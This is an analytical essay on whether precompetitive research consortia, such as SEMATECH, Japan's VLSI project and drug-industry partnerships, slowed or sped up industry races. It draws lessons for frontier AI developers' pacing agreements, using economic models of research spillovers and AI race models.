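# Did Precompetitive Research Consortia Slow Racing or Speed It Up?

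## What precompetitive consortia are and how racing can be measured

A precompetitive research consortium is a standing body through which rival firms fund, run or pool research while still competing on the resulting products. Firms in semiconductors, drugs, aviation and cars have all shared research or data with rivals, and it is not obvious whether doing so calms a race or speeds it up. The question now matters to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. In July 2026, 1,171 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that competitive pressure keeps any one company from slowing down alone. On 12 September, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,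 had prompted this with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which asked developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Older industries have long experience of rivals sharing findings and standards, and some of it bears on what AI developers could expect.

Precompetitive research is work whose results rivals agree to share because none of them expects to win customers by keeping those results private. *Extending the Spectrum of Precompetitive Collaboration in Oncology Research*, the Institute of Medicine's summary of a February 2010 workshop, gives a looser definition from Steven Weber's book *The Success of Open Source*: "competitors sharing early stages of research that benefit all". The weakness of this definition is the word "early", since firms keep plenty of early research private. Slides that the Institute of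 Medicine (2010) used at the same workshop don't mention the stage of research and instead give three conditions: the problem is critical for progress, no single organisation can feasibly tackle it, and nobody can make a stand-alone profit from the answer. I think the last condition matters most.

 Research can be critical and ruinously expensive, and a firm will still keep it to itself if it can sell the answer.

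What firms count as precompetitive also changes over time. The label mostly reflects their judgement that sharing the work will do them little harm. In drug research, the usual boundary is the patenting of an optimised lead compound, the molecule a company has refined and chosen to develop, according to the review *Common characteristics of open source software development and applicability for drug discovery*. But *Donated chemical probes for open science* describes a decade in which drug companies came to share work they had once kept almost entirely to themselves. The label has no legal weight. No American court or antitrust agency has ever recognised "pre-competitive" work as immune from challenge, Contreras writes in the University of Utah's *Pre-Competitive Collaboration in the Biopharma Industry*, and regulators hold that rivals can harm competition at any stage of working together.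 People in the industry still widely assume that the law permits and encourages such projects, according to Contreras and Vertinsky (2016) in *Pre-Competition*.

### Who takes part and who gets the results

The Institute of Medicine slides sort collaborations by who may contribute and who may use the output. Some limit both to members. In SEMATECH, the American chip makers' consortium founded in 1987, a member could patent an invention only if it let all other members use the invention royalty-free.

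Other bodies restrict who does the work but give the results to everyone. The Structural Genomics Consortium, with laboratories in Toronto, Oxford and Stockholm, works out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins that drugs might act on. It files no patents and puts its data in the public domain well before its scientists publish papers on them. Its director, Aled Edwards, described the arrangement at a second workshop, which the Institute of Medicine summarised in *Establishing Precompetitive Collaborations to Stimulate Genomics-Driven Product Development* (2011). Edwards said that if a potential partner wants patents, the consortium ends negotiations after about two minutes. The Human Blood Plasma Metabolome Consortium, which five companies agreed to fund, is less strict. It publishes everything, but only after a short embargo that gives the funders a head start.

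Open Source Drug Discovery, which the Indian government launched in 2008 with $38 million, is open at both ends. Anyone may join, and the project has committed itself to releasing any resulting drug free of intellectual property claims. (The remaining combination, open entry with closed results, describes a prize contest such as the Netflix Prize, which is closer to a purchase than to a consortium.)

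These rules affect racing because they determine whose lead shrinks when results are shared. Sharing results only among members may reduce rivalry between them while helping all of them compete against outsiders. Sharing results openly also helps outsiders, including any who would otherwise have been too far behind to compete.

### What passes between rivals

Membership rules say little about content, and content probably matters more. Rivals can share at least five different things:

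- Product research makes the product itself better or sooner. In December 2009 Merck and AstraZeneca began a joint human trial of a cancer treatment that combined one experimental compound from each company. Pearl Huang, who put the deal together at Merck, did not regard it as precompetitive at all, because success would give the company a huge advantage.
- Tools and standards help everyone work, whatever they are making. The Pistoia Alliance, a group of more than 20 mostly pharmaceutical companies, develops common terms and processes for the early stages of drug discovery. Bryn Williams-Jones of Pfizer complained that without such collaboration every company builds more or less the same data pipeline and wastes "large piles of money".
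- Timetables tell rivals when to expect something. A research roadmap gives firms dates to aim at. A pacing agreement does the reverse and limits how fast they may develop or release.
- Hazard and incident data record what went wrong, or could. Drug companies' candidates for sharing include the toxicity of compounds and the results of failed trials. Companies tend not to release data when a new drug target fails in patients, Edwards said, and so other patients go on receiving drugs that do nothing or do harm.
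- Safety methods are ways of finding or preventing harm. The Critical Path Institute, a nonprofit that the US drug regulator helped to found, runs a consortium in which companies exchange their methods of testing drugs for safety. Frontier AI developers have a body of their own for sharing safety information, the Frontier Model Forum.

Two AI companies can tell each other about a dangerous flaw without agreeing on a release date, and this difference between sharing findings and coordinating timetables already has legal consequences. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on a suit that challenges an alleged agreement to slow down. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill with a narrower focus, meant to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate collaboration on AI security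 risks.

Still, the categories overlap, because safety information can also speed up research. Suppose a drug company learns from a rival that a family of compounds damages the liver, and drops its own candidate a year earlier than it otherwise would have. Volunteers avoid the harm, and the company's chemists move to something more promising sooner. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes a related tension in Anthropic's strategy. Rivals can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and a leading company has more power to move others towards good practice, but being ahead "also accelerates the field".

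### Three outcomes that "racing" runs together

Racing means spending more or moving faster because there is an extra reward for finishing before a rival. A claim that a consortium slowed a race could refer to the pace of the whole field, the money firms spend competing (including on duplicate research), or corner-cutting, where a firm reduces care, testing or quality to finish sooner. One of these can increase while another decreases.

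Drug research shows how much the first two measures of racing can differ. By the oncology workshop's figures, spending on research and development had grown about fifty-fold since 1970, while the number of new drugs approved each year was no higher than it had been 50 years before.

Advocates of consortia often promise both savings and speed. Vertinsky's *Patents, Partnerships, and the Pre-Competitive Collaboration Myth in Pharmaceutical Innovation* describes the hope that public-private partnerships will waste less on duplicated failures and speed up innovation. Both are clearly good for a cancer drug, but if a technology's developers say they need more time to make it safe, faster innovation may be a problem even though the savings are still welcome.

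Corner-cutting is the hardest of the three to measure, because less testing is not always worse testing. Laura Esserman, who was helping to run a breast cancer trial called I-SPY 2, forecast that its design could halve the clinical testing time for a new drug with half the number of volunteers. The trial uses biomarkers, measurable signs of how a tumour is likely to respond, to match patients to drugs. If the matching works, a smaller trial can give an equally reliable answer. Hours of testing are therefore a poor measure on their own. It is better to count the failures that get past the tests, such as crashes per flight, injuries per patient or published results that turn out wrong. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, suggested something similar for AI in an interview for *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). He proposed judging AI as people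 judge airlines, by punctuality and by the absence of crashes. These are separate measures, since an airline can do well on one and fail the other.

Even counts of failures can mislead. When firms start pooling incident reports, the number of known incidents may rise only because people are now reporting them. A fair count has to come from a source that the sharing scheme did not change.

Suppose three firms are developing a new battery, and a car maker has promised a large order to whichever launches first. Each firm spends $30 million and 12 months measuring the same materials, then takes another 12 months to design its product. Their engineers want six months of fire testing, but each firm allows only four because it is competing for the order. Together, the firms spend $90 million on materials research, and they launch after 28 months.

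Now the three firms form a consortium for the materials work. They spend $45 million between them, and the larger joint team finishes in eight months. Design still takes 12 months, and the firms still allow four months for fire testing because the order goes to the first to launch. Spending on materials research has halved and the batteries arrive four months sooner, but the firms cut corners as much as before. If each firm spends the $15 million it saved on more designers, development speeds up further.

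If the firms had instead pooled reports of past battery fires, four months of testing might have caught more faults, but the firms would still have been under pressure to stop at four months. Only a change in the order, or a rule or agreement that all three test for six months, would directly reduce that pressure.

The example favors the consortium by assuming that it starts work at once. The blood plasma consortium took about a year and a half to set up, and universities put up more obstacles than drug companies did. A delay like that would be several times longer than the four months gained, at least on the first project.

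### The missing comparison

No one can observe how the same industry would have developed without the consortium. Researchers usually compare it with the industry before the consortium formed, which is a weak substitute.

Members choose to join consortia. The Structural Genomics Consortium turns away partners who want patents, so it attracts those who mind sharing least, and some of them might have published anyway. It met its main milestone a year early, which is good evidence that it was well run, but not of what its scientists would have done elsewhere. Consortia also choose their subjects. The Biomarkers Consortium, a joint project of drug companies and US health agencies, declines work that bears directly on a compound a particular company is developing. That policy is sensible, but it means the consortium operates where rivalry was already weak, so finding little racing there wouldn't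 show what effect the consortium had.

Consortia also tend to form in bad times. William Spencer, chair emeritus of SEMATECH, listed "crisis" among the things essential to getting it started. Industries sometimes recover from a crisis for reasons unrelated to joint research, and a consortium founded during the crisis will then look like the cause. Pressure to cut research spending can also lead companies to form a consortium, so if spending falls afterwards, the consortium may not be the cause. Stephen Eck of Eli Lilly told the oncology workshop that pressure on research budgets had pushed drug companies towards working together, at a time when Pfizer planned to cut its research spending by $3 billion.

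The workshop did hear about one deliberate test. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School ran a two-week contest to solve a genomics problem. Contestants competed in secret during the first week and could see and reuse each other's work in the second. The top 34 entries beat the existing state of the art by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and the sharing week produced the better results. Sharing may well account for most of the improvement, but its effect can't be isolated, because entrants in the second week already had a week's work behind them and would presumably have improved somewhat even in secret. The reported results also cover performance and efficiency, not whether anyone grew more or less careful.

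Testimony has the same gap. Gregory Curt of AstraZeneca recalled that many people at Merck were very worried when the company published the structure of a protein central to its HIV drug programme. He said the programme suffered no harm and the field advanced. He may be right, but nobody knows how either would have fared if Merck had kept the structure private.

A convincing comparison needs a group that did not share but otherwise resembled the group that did. This is quite feasible for research topics. Edwards pointed out that 90 percent of papers on protein kinases, a large family of enzymes, cover only 10 percent of these kinases. A consortium with research tools ready for 40 neglected kinases could release the tools for 20 chosen at random immediately and hold back the rest for two years. Researchers could then compare how soon useful results appeared in each set, how many laboratories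 paid for the same experiment, and how many findings failed when someone repeated them.

Since nobody will randomly assign companies to consortia, the next best method is to compare firms affected by a change they did not choose with similar firms that were unaffected. The change could be a court order or a new statute that forces or forbids sharing from a certain date. The two groups should have followed similar trends before it. Spillover, the part of one firm's research that benefits its rivals, complicates even this comparison. Comparing members with outsiders will understate a consortium's effect on pace if it publishes everything and outsiders speed up too, and will overstate the effect if it keeps its results closed and outsiders lose ground because of it.

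## What economic models predict when rivals share

When rival firms cooperate on research, they may do more of it or less, depending on how much each firm's research spills over to its rivals. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) introduced the two-firm model that economists still commonly use to predict which will happen. In one version, the firms agree on their research budgets but still compete for customers, much as members of a precompetitive consortium do.

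### Sharing results and setting budgets together

Both firms sell the same product at a price of a − bQ, which falls as their combined output Q rises. Each firm starts with a unit cost of A and does research to lower it. Firm i's unit cost becomes A − xᵢ − βxⱼ, where xᵢ is its own research and xⱼ is its rival's. The spillover β runs from 0, where nothing reaches the rival, to 1, where the rival benefits as much as the firm that did the work. Research costs a firm γx²/2, so doubling x quadruples the cost. The firms choose how much research to do, then how much to produce.

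Each unit of research by a rival helps a firm by lowering its unit cost by β, the spillover rate, but hurts it by lowering the rival's unit cost by a full unit. A firm's output responds twice as strongly to its own cost as to its rival's, so the net effect is proportional to 2β − 1. The firm therefore gains from its rival's research if β is above one half and loses if it is below.

When each firm sets its own budget, it ignores this effect on the other and chooses

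x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)].

When the two set budgets jointly to maximise their combined profit, each does

x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²].

Two firms that plan their research together do more of it than two that plan separately only if β, the level of spillover, is above one half. Below that level, research mostly takes business from the other firm, so firms that plan together will agree to do less of it.

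Suppose a − A = 10, b = 1 and γ = 4. Each firm's total cost reduction, x(1 + β), includes gains from both firms' research and is the model's closest equivalent to pace. The last column of the table changes one assumption, discussed below.

| Arrangement | Total cost reduction | Research spending per firm | Cost reduction if firms pool spending, not results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little spillover (β = 0.2), separate budgets | 1.36 | 2.58 | 1.11 |
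| Little spillover (β = 0.2), joint budgets | 0.87 | 1.05 | 0.71 |
| Full sharing (β = 1), separate budgets | 1.25 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Full sharing (β = 1), joint budgets | 2.86 | 4.08 | 1.25 |

When firms coordinate their research budgets but share no more than before, progress falls by over a third. Each firm's profit rises from about 11.8 to 12.1, and customers get fewer goods. If firms share everything but still set their own budgets, research spending falls by 70 percent, yet their costs fall almost as much as they did without sharing. Progress becomes much faster only when firms both share everything and fund the research jointly.

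The jump to 2.86 depends on how the model combines the firms' research. In the 1988 model, two firms that each spend 2 cut their costs by 1 on their own, or by 2 with full sharing, because their discoveries never overlap. A single laboratory would have to spend 8 to achieve a reduction of 2, twice the firms' combined spending. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992) had firms pool their spending instead of their results. *On the Prisoner's Dilemma in R&D with Input Spillovers* (Burr, Knauff and Stepanova, 2013) sets out that version, in which two firms that each spend 2 get the reduction that one laboratory would get for 4, about 1.41.

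The table's last column shows the results of this change with the same research costs. Joint budgets still raise research only when the spillover is above one half. But full sharing with joint budgets now yields about an eighth more progress than the first row, instead of twice as much. Full sharing with separate budgets cuts progress nearly in half, because each firm leaves the other to pay for research. Amir compared the two models in *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers* (2000) and judged the 1988 one to be of "questionable validity for large spillover values". A consortium that shares everything has such a value, so the direction of these effects is more trustworthy than their size.

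It is unclear whether real research leaks more than half of its value to rivals. In an erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) expected generic precompetitive research to spill over more than applied development. If so, consortia tend to work where joint budgets speed research up. Burr and colleagues think spillovers in most industries may be below 0.2, though they concede that nobody has yet shown this. They also find that firms gain most from setting research budgets jointly when there are no spillovers. Without spillovers, two firms can get stuck in a race that leaves both worse off than if neither had done any research, and a joint budget gets them out of it. Customers are worse off as a result, so Burr and colleagues want antitrust authorities to be warier of research cooperation where spillovers are low.

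Actual consortia fit none of the rows neatly. Flamm and Wang point out in *SEMATECH Revisited* that members of the American chip consortium funded common projects while competing on others that they guarded closely, and that part of the industry stayed outside. They also show how sharing can raise private research. Suppose two companies must each complete $30 million of groundwork before a $20 million project of their own, which would earn $45 million. Neither will start alone. If they split the groundwork, each pays $35 million in total and both go ahead. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* formally models firms that do joint and private research at the same time, and similarly finds that sharing information increases both.

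Sharing may also bring in more competitors, which is mostly welcome in the chip industry. Flamm and Wang note that if members get the same research for less money, their profits rise and new firms have a reason to enter.

### When speed is dangerous

None of these models includes safety. Research only lowers costs, and in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model the socially best outcome has more research than the firms choose under any arrangement. That ranking is no guide for a technology that may be moving too fast, and firms in the model have no way to cut corners on safety.

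*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone. All teams in a race have the same level of "enmity", which measures how much they mind losing and can vary from one race to another. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

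With two teams, enmity 1 and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, because both choose full safety. The chance is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if both know each other's as well. A team that can see a rival close behind has a strong reason to cut corners, whereas a team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak. Seeing rivals' capabilities can also lower the risk. With enmity and μ both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78 percent when teams know only their own capability and 67 percent when they know everyone's.

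This matters for consortia because engineers who meet regularly to discuss hazards will learn something about their rivals' progress. But the model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models races in which a team with a lower score sometimes wins. It finds that knowing rivals' capabilities is then safer than knowing only one's own, unless the race is so decisive that a small lead nearly guarantees a win. Some teams learn that they are far apart and ease off, and those that are close have less to gain from a small reduction in safety.

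In their historical examples, both ignorance of a rival's progress and knowledge of it sped up a race. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, so the United States built its own rapidly. By the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviets had 4. The public launch of Sputnik in 1957 pushed Eisenhower to hurry a satellite programme that he had not treated as urgent.

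Sharing capability findings can also change which countries take risks. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that when rivals are only moderately hostile, a country that is behind won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Help with capability could then lead a second country to use it. *The IAEA Solution* (2022), a preliminary draft by Stafford and Trager, explores a bargain that avoids this. The leader shares some discoveries, and in return the laggard stays away from the most dangerous line of work. The deal can hold because the laggard can start racing again if the leader stops sharing. When the stakes are high, the deal works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large.

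### Rivals that can respond to each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety once. Firms that watch each other for years can threaten to speed up if a rival does, which changes the value of information about rivals. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop, from a full stop to a maximum speed of 1. The level of capability that is safe rises at a fixed speed g. Whenever the more advanced firm exceeds that level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

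The firms' behavior depends on how dangerous it is to race ahead of the line. If the danger is low, they race and cannot sustain a slower pace. If it is in a middle range, both racing and pacing are stable, because each firm races if it expects the other to race, and both pace if each expects the other to respond in kind. If the danger is high enough, constant racing by both firms is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival does not.

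Faster safety progress favours restraint because a firm that stays on the line gives up less growth. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, and the risk of disaster above the line is constant. If the line rises at a fraction g of the maximum development speed, pacing becomes possible once that risk reaches (1 − g)(2 − 1), and universal racing stops being stable above (1 − g) × 2. These cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 when g is 0.5, and 0.1 and 0.2 when g is 0.9. A risk of 0.3 would therefore mean racing in the first case and pacing in the second.

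Concealment makes a pacing agreement harder to sustain. When firms see each other's progress only on release, a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range of danger, Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing survives only if the delay between building a model and releasing it is short enough. So showing rivals one's progress can worsen a single race, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, but it can also make a lasting pacing agreement possible.

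### Spending safety on speed

That result depends heavily on the assumption that safety rises on its own, at a speed nobody in the race affects. A second family of models lets firms choose how to use better safety methods. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) describes a "safety tax", meaning that a more capable system costs more to make equally safe. The paper measures this tax with a number, θ. If θ is 0.5, a 1 percent increase in performance lowers safety by about half a percent for the same safety effort.

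A breakthrough that lowers the cost of safety lets a developer build the same system more safely, or a more powerful one at the old level of risk. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) made an interactive version of such a model, the *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* uses it to explain how companies could all learn to make AI safer and a few years later deploy systems as risky as before. The group compares this to cyclists who ride less carefully once they have helmets. Helmets still make cyclists safer on balance, but competition between AI developers can cancel out the entire safety benefit.

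Companies don't always respond to a safety discovery by building more powerful systems. If they are already building the most powerful systems they can afford, they can't trade the extra safety for more power, so risk falls. A modest discovery therefore helps most among careless companies, which are already at that limit, and may do little among fairly careful ones. Total risk can even rise, but Modeling Cooperation considers the conditions for that too restrictive to be likely in practice.

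### Gan's model of three laboratories

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) combines several of these elements in a numerical model. Three laboratories go through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to put into capability research. A fixed 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

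Gan separates two causes of racing among three laboratories. One is the contest for commercial leadership, in which a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. The other is shared hazard, because each laboratory adds to a danger that falls on everyone but counts only a third of what it adds. Gan measures this danger as a cumulative hazard, on a scale where 1.39 means a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets one research share for all three, the laboratories do best to accept another month's delay if it lowers the hazard by at least 0.0025, which just offsets the loss from waiting. A racing laboratory accepts the delay only if the hazard falls by at least 0.083. Of that, 0.0025 offsets the loss from waiting, 0.005 comes from ignoring the others' share of the hazard, and 0.075 comes from the contest.

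In the model, three racing laboratories put half of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for them as a group, they put in 0.06 percent and finish in 69 months, and the chance falls to 6 percent. Removing the contest alone lowers the chance to 12 percent, while making laboratories count all the hazard they add, with the contest still in place, lowers it to 33 percent. The contest therefore accounts for nearly all of the gap between 75 and 6 percent if it is removed first, but about 65 percent when averaged over both orders.

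Gan describes the calibration as illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, the contest's average share drops to 44 percent. The laboratories in the model also earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period and cannot change course partway through. The 69 months should carry little weight as a forecast, but the reasoning about incentives is more useful.

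That reasoning has a surprising consequence for capability sharing. If every laboratory published all its capability findings at once, the three would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. None could get ahead, so speed would win no prize. Each would also know that its own discoveries advanced all three laboratories, and so would bear the full hazard that they created. Gan lists three ways in which real releases fall short:

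- A laboratory that publishes after a delay keeps its head start for that long, which brings back part of the contest.
- Laboratories keep some research private, and they can still race on that.
- Published findings reach foreign rivals, whom the model leaves out.

Another assumption matters at least as much for consortia. Gan treats the pooled research effort as the average of the laboratories' efforts, so three laboratories that share everything advance no faster than one working alone at the same research share. This removes the gain from dividing up the work, which made full sharing so productive in the 1988 model. Publication could make each laboratory less eager to hurry and still speed up the field, if the laboratories built on each other's results instead of repeating the experiments.

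In the model, better safety research has the more familiar effect of making laboratories race faster, which offsets part of the safety gain. Suppose each month of safety research yields 25 percent more knowledge. If the laboratories kept their old research share, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But with less danger left to remove, another month of delay is worth less to them, while the reward for getting ahead is unchanged. They therefore raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 66 percent. Across the larger improvements that Gan tries, the faster race cancels 26 to 34 percent of the gain, much less than the total loss that Modeling Cooperation warns of.

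Gan's result also conflicts with Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which faster safety progress encourages pacing. In their model, a firm that stays on the safety line faces no danger, so it gives up less by holding back when the line rises faster. In Gan's model, some danger always remains, and safety research can only reduce it. Which model is more realistic depends on whether developers can identify a level of capability that is actually safe at a given time.

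A laboratory that slows down alone achieves little. If it adopts the common rule's research share and its rivals do not have to, they cut their own share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the industry gets 27 percent of the reduction in risk it would get if the rule bound all three laboratories. Gan is also unimpressed by the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six companies committed to safety controls and audits. The Accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race. Audits could still lower risk by making laboratories do more safety work. If they raised the safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, even though capability research would grow to 75 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be 4 percent.

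More competitors can also intensify a race. In Gan's baseline, laboratories put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research when there are two of them and 95 percent, the most the model allows, when there are four. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), also find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. If sharing attracts new entrants, as Flamm and Wang expect, it could intensify a race even while saving every member money.

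### Predictions that the cases can test

Older industries cannot settle how likely an AI catastrophe is, but they can test several of the mechanisms.

- Chip makers that pool results and still choose their own budgets should spend less without speeding up the field. If they also commit to joint funding, chip generations should arrive faster. Higher private spending after they join would favour Flamm and Wang's account, in which shared groundwork makes more private projects worthwhile.
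- Instant publication of genome data or protein structures should weaken the race to be first among those who publish. It should do much less against an outsider that can use the data and keep its own findings back.
- Drug companies and airlines that share safety information should have fewer failures. Where they can turn the extra safety into shorter tests or bolder products, they should lose some of that gain. Where a regulator or a physical limit prevents this, they should keep nearly all of it.
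- Car makers that agree on how fast to introduce a technology should slow down if each can see what the others are doing. They should be most willing to agree where research mainly takes customers from one another, even if the public would be better off with the race.

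## How SEMATECH and Japan's consortia changed research spending

SEMATECH was the best-known research consortium in the United States, but in 2003 Flamm and Wang found only three rigorous studies of its effects. One covered its members' research spending, another the returns on its projects, and the third share prices. Economists have compared well over a hundred government-sponsored consortia in Japan. Their findings also help explain SEMATECH, which was partly a copy of a Japanese project.

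### Japan's VLSI project

The VLSI project was named after "very large-scale integration", which means packing very many circuits onto one chip. Its main phase ran from 1976 to 1980. Sakakibara's *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan* dates the project from 1975 to 1985 and puts its budget at 130 billion yen ($591 million), of which the government paid 22 percent. All the major Japanese chip makers took part, developing advanced manufacturing methods together while still competing in the chip market.

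The Japanese government had promoted joint research since 1959, when it launched a project with aircraft makers to develop a turboprop plane. A 1961 law let companies pool money and researchers in nonprofit associations and gave them tax breaks for it. The government then cut its subsidies to individual companies, so a company that wanted substantial public money for research had to join a consortium. Consortia also gave researchers at rival companies a reason to exchange knowledge. Researchers in the United States already talked to their counterparts at rival companies, partly to improve their chances of a job there, but large Japanese companies employed people for life, so knowledge had fewer ways to spread between them.

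Japanese companies led the world chip market after the project, and people in both countries gave it much of the credit. This may have been too much, since Sakakibara's research found no clear link between consortia and an industry's competitiveness. But American chip makers were losing ground and wanted a similar project, and Congress had already relaxed antitrust law in 1984 for joint research.

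### What SEMATECH's members pooled

In 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that the decline of American chip makers might threaten national security. Fourteen companies formed SEMATECH in 1987 and 1988, with a budget of about $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department. Only American-owned companies could join, and in 1988 the consortium turned away a Japanese chip maker. Flamm and Wang identify the company as NEC, but Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, identify it as Hitachi's American subsidiary.

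Each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. These limits favoured large companies. A company with sales of $20 million would have paid 5 percent, while one with sales of $3 billion would have paid only half a percent. Members also lent SEMATECH about 220 of the 400 technical staff at its site in Austin, Texas, for 6 to 30 months. Several executives said later that this was the easiest way to bring the consortium's technology back to their companies.

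SEMATECH's members pooled knowledge of how to manufacture chips. The consortium did not design or sell chips, and it did not limit members' own research, which they kept to themselves. The original plan included production lines. According to the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989), the consortium meant to show in 1989 that it could make memory chips in factory quantities using 0.8-micron technology, and to start on 0.5 microns in 1990. A micron is a thousandth of a millimetre, and narrower lines let a maker fit more circuits on a chip. SEMATECH's engineers bought manufacturing equipment, experimented with it and passed on what they learned to the members.

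At first, an equipment maker that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year, and members had exclusive use of the consortium's know-how for two years. Equipment makers and non-members objected fiercely. SEMATECH suspended the sales ban in late 1991 and also dropped the two-year rule, though members could still get new machines six to nine months before anyone else.

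By 1991, SEMATECH was spending most of its budget on projects with equipment makers: about $130 million of $233 million, compared with less than $30 million two years earlier. This was meant to give American chip makers better domestic suppliers, but not every member wanted to pay for that. LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving. Harris left too, in 1992 according to Flamm and Wang, or in January 1993 according to Irwin and Klenow. All three companies complained that SEMATECH had strayed from developing processes for more advanced chips and was giving cash to equipment companies instead.

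About 80 percent of SEMATECH's research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*. A new plan in 1992 also set a goal of introducing new chip technologies at shorter intervals.

SEMATECH's federal funding ended by mutual agreement in fiscal 1996, and its members then paid in more than they had before. Flamm and Wang think the only certain thing about SEMATECH is that many of its members must have found it worth the money.

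### Irwin and Klenow's estimate

Irwin and Klenow asked whether membership made companies spend more or less on research. They described two reasons for joining. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, companies join to hold each other to funding research that benefits all members but that each would otherwise leave to the others. This raises their spending by at most the roughly $100 million a year that they paid in. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, they join to replace several private projects with one joint project, which lowers their spending.

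The accounts of 71 American companies whose main business was semiconductors, covering 1970 to 1993, show that SEMATECH members' average research spending rose from 10.5 percent of sales before 1988 to 11.4 percent afterwards. The average for non-members rose much more, from 7.4 to 11.3 percent.

Part of that gap might come from new companies entering the industry, since young companies often spend heavily on research before they have much to sell. Irwin and Klenow therefore adjusted for each company's usual level of research, its spending in the previous year, its age, and anything that affected the whole industry in a given year. After these adjustments, members' research spending as a share of sales was 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points lower than non-members', depending on the method.

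The SEMATECH members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so a reduction of 1.4 percent of sales comes to about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of what the whole sample would otherwise have spent on research. Irwin and Klenow took this as evidence that members were sharing research. They also polled all 14 current and former members, and five replied. Three said that SEMATECH had not changed their total research spending, and two said that it had let them spend less.

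### Flamm and Wang's re-examination

Only 6 of the 71 companies behind the estimate had ever belonged to SEMATECH. The data excluded IBM, AT&T, Hewlett-Packard and other members because chips were not their largest business. Many of the 65 nonmembers in the data make poor comparisons. Flamm and Wang found that 10 designed chips but did not manufacture them, 11 made only simple devices such as single transistors, and 12 were not chip makers. Only 11 of the 71 companies, including all 6 members, made a broad range of chips.

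The published figures also contained mistakes. Irwin and Klenow had calculated each effect twice, once counting all companies equally and once giving more weight to those with more assets. When Flamm and Wang reran the calculations on the original data, the weighted effect was again −1.53 percent of sales, but the unweighted effect was −0.01 percent, not the published −1.04. The published number was about a hundred times too large, apparently because it was on the wrong scale. An effect of −0.01 percent of members' 1991 sales is about $2 million, not $300 million.

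Flamm and Wang then tried more comparable groups of companies, extended the data to 1998 and added 46 companies. The table shows some of their estimated changes in research spending, as a percentage of sales, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Companies compared | All companies count equally | Companies with more assets count for more |
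|---|---|---|
| All 71, as published | −1.04 (0.56) | −1.53 (0.45) |
| All 71, re-estimated | −0.01 (0.56) | −1.53 (0.52) |
| Broad-range chip makers, to 1993 | −0.21 (0.89) | −1.29 (0.90) |
| All makers and designers of integrated circuits, to 1993 | 0.07 (0.66) | −1.21 (0.58) |
| Broad-range chip makers, to 1998 | 1.24 (0.77) | −2.28 (1.13) |
| All makers and designers of integrated circuits, to 1998 | −6.53 (3.65) | −3.70 (1.24) |

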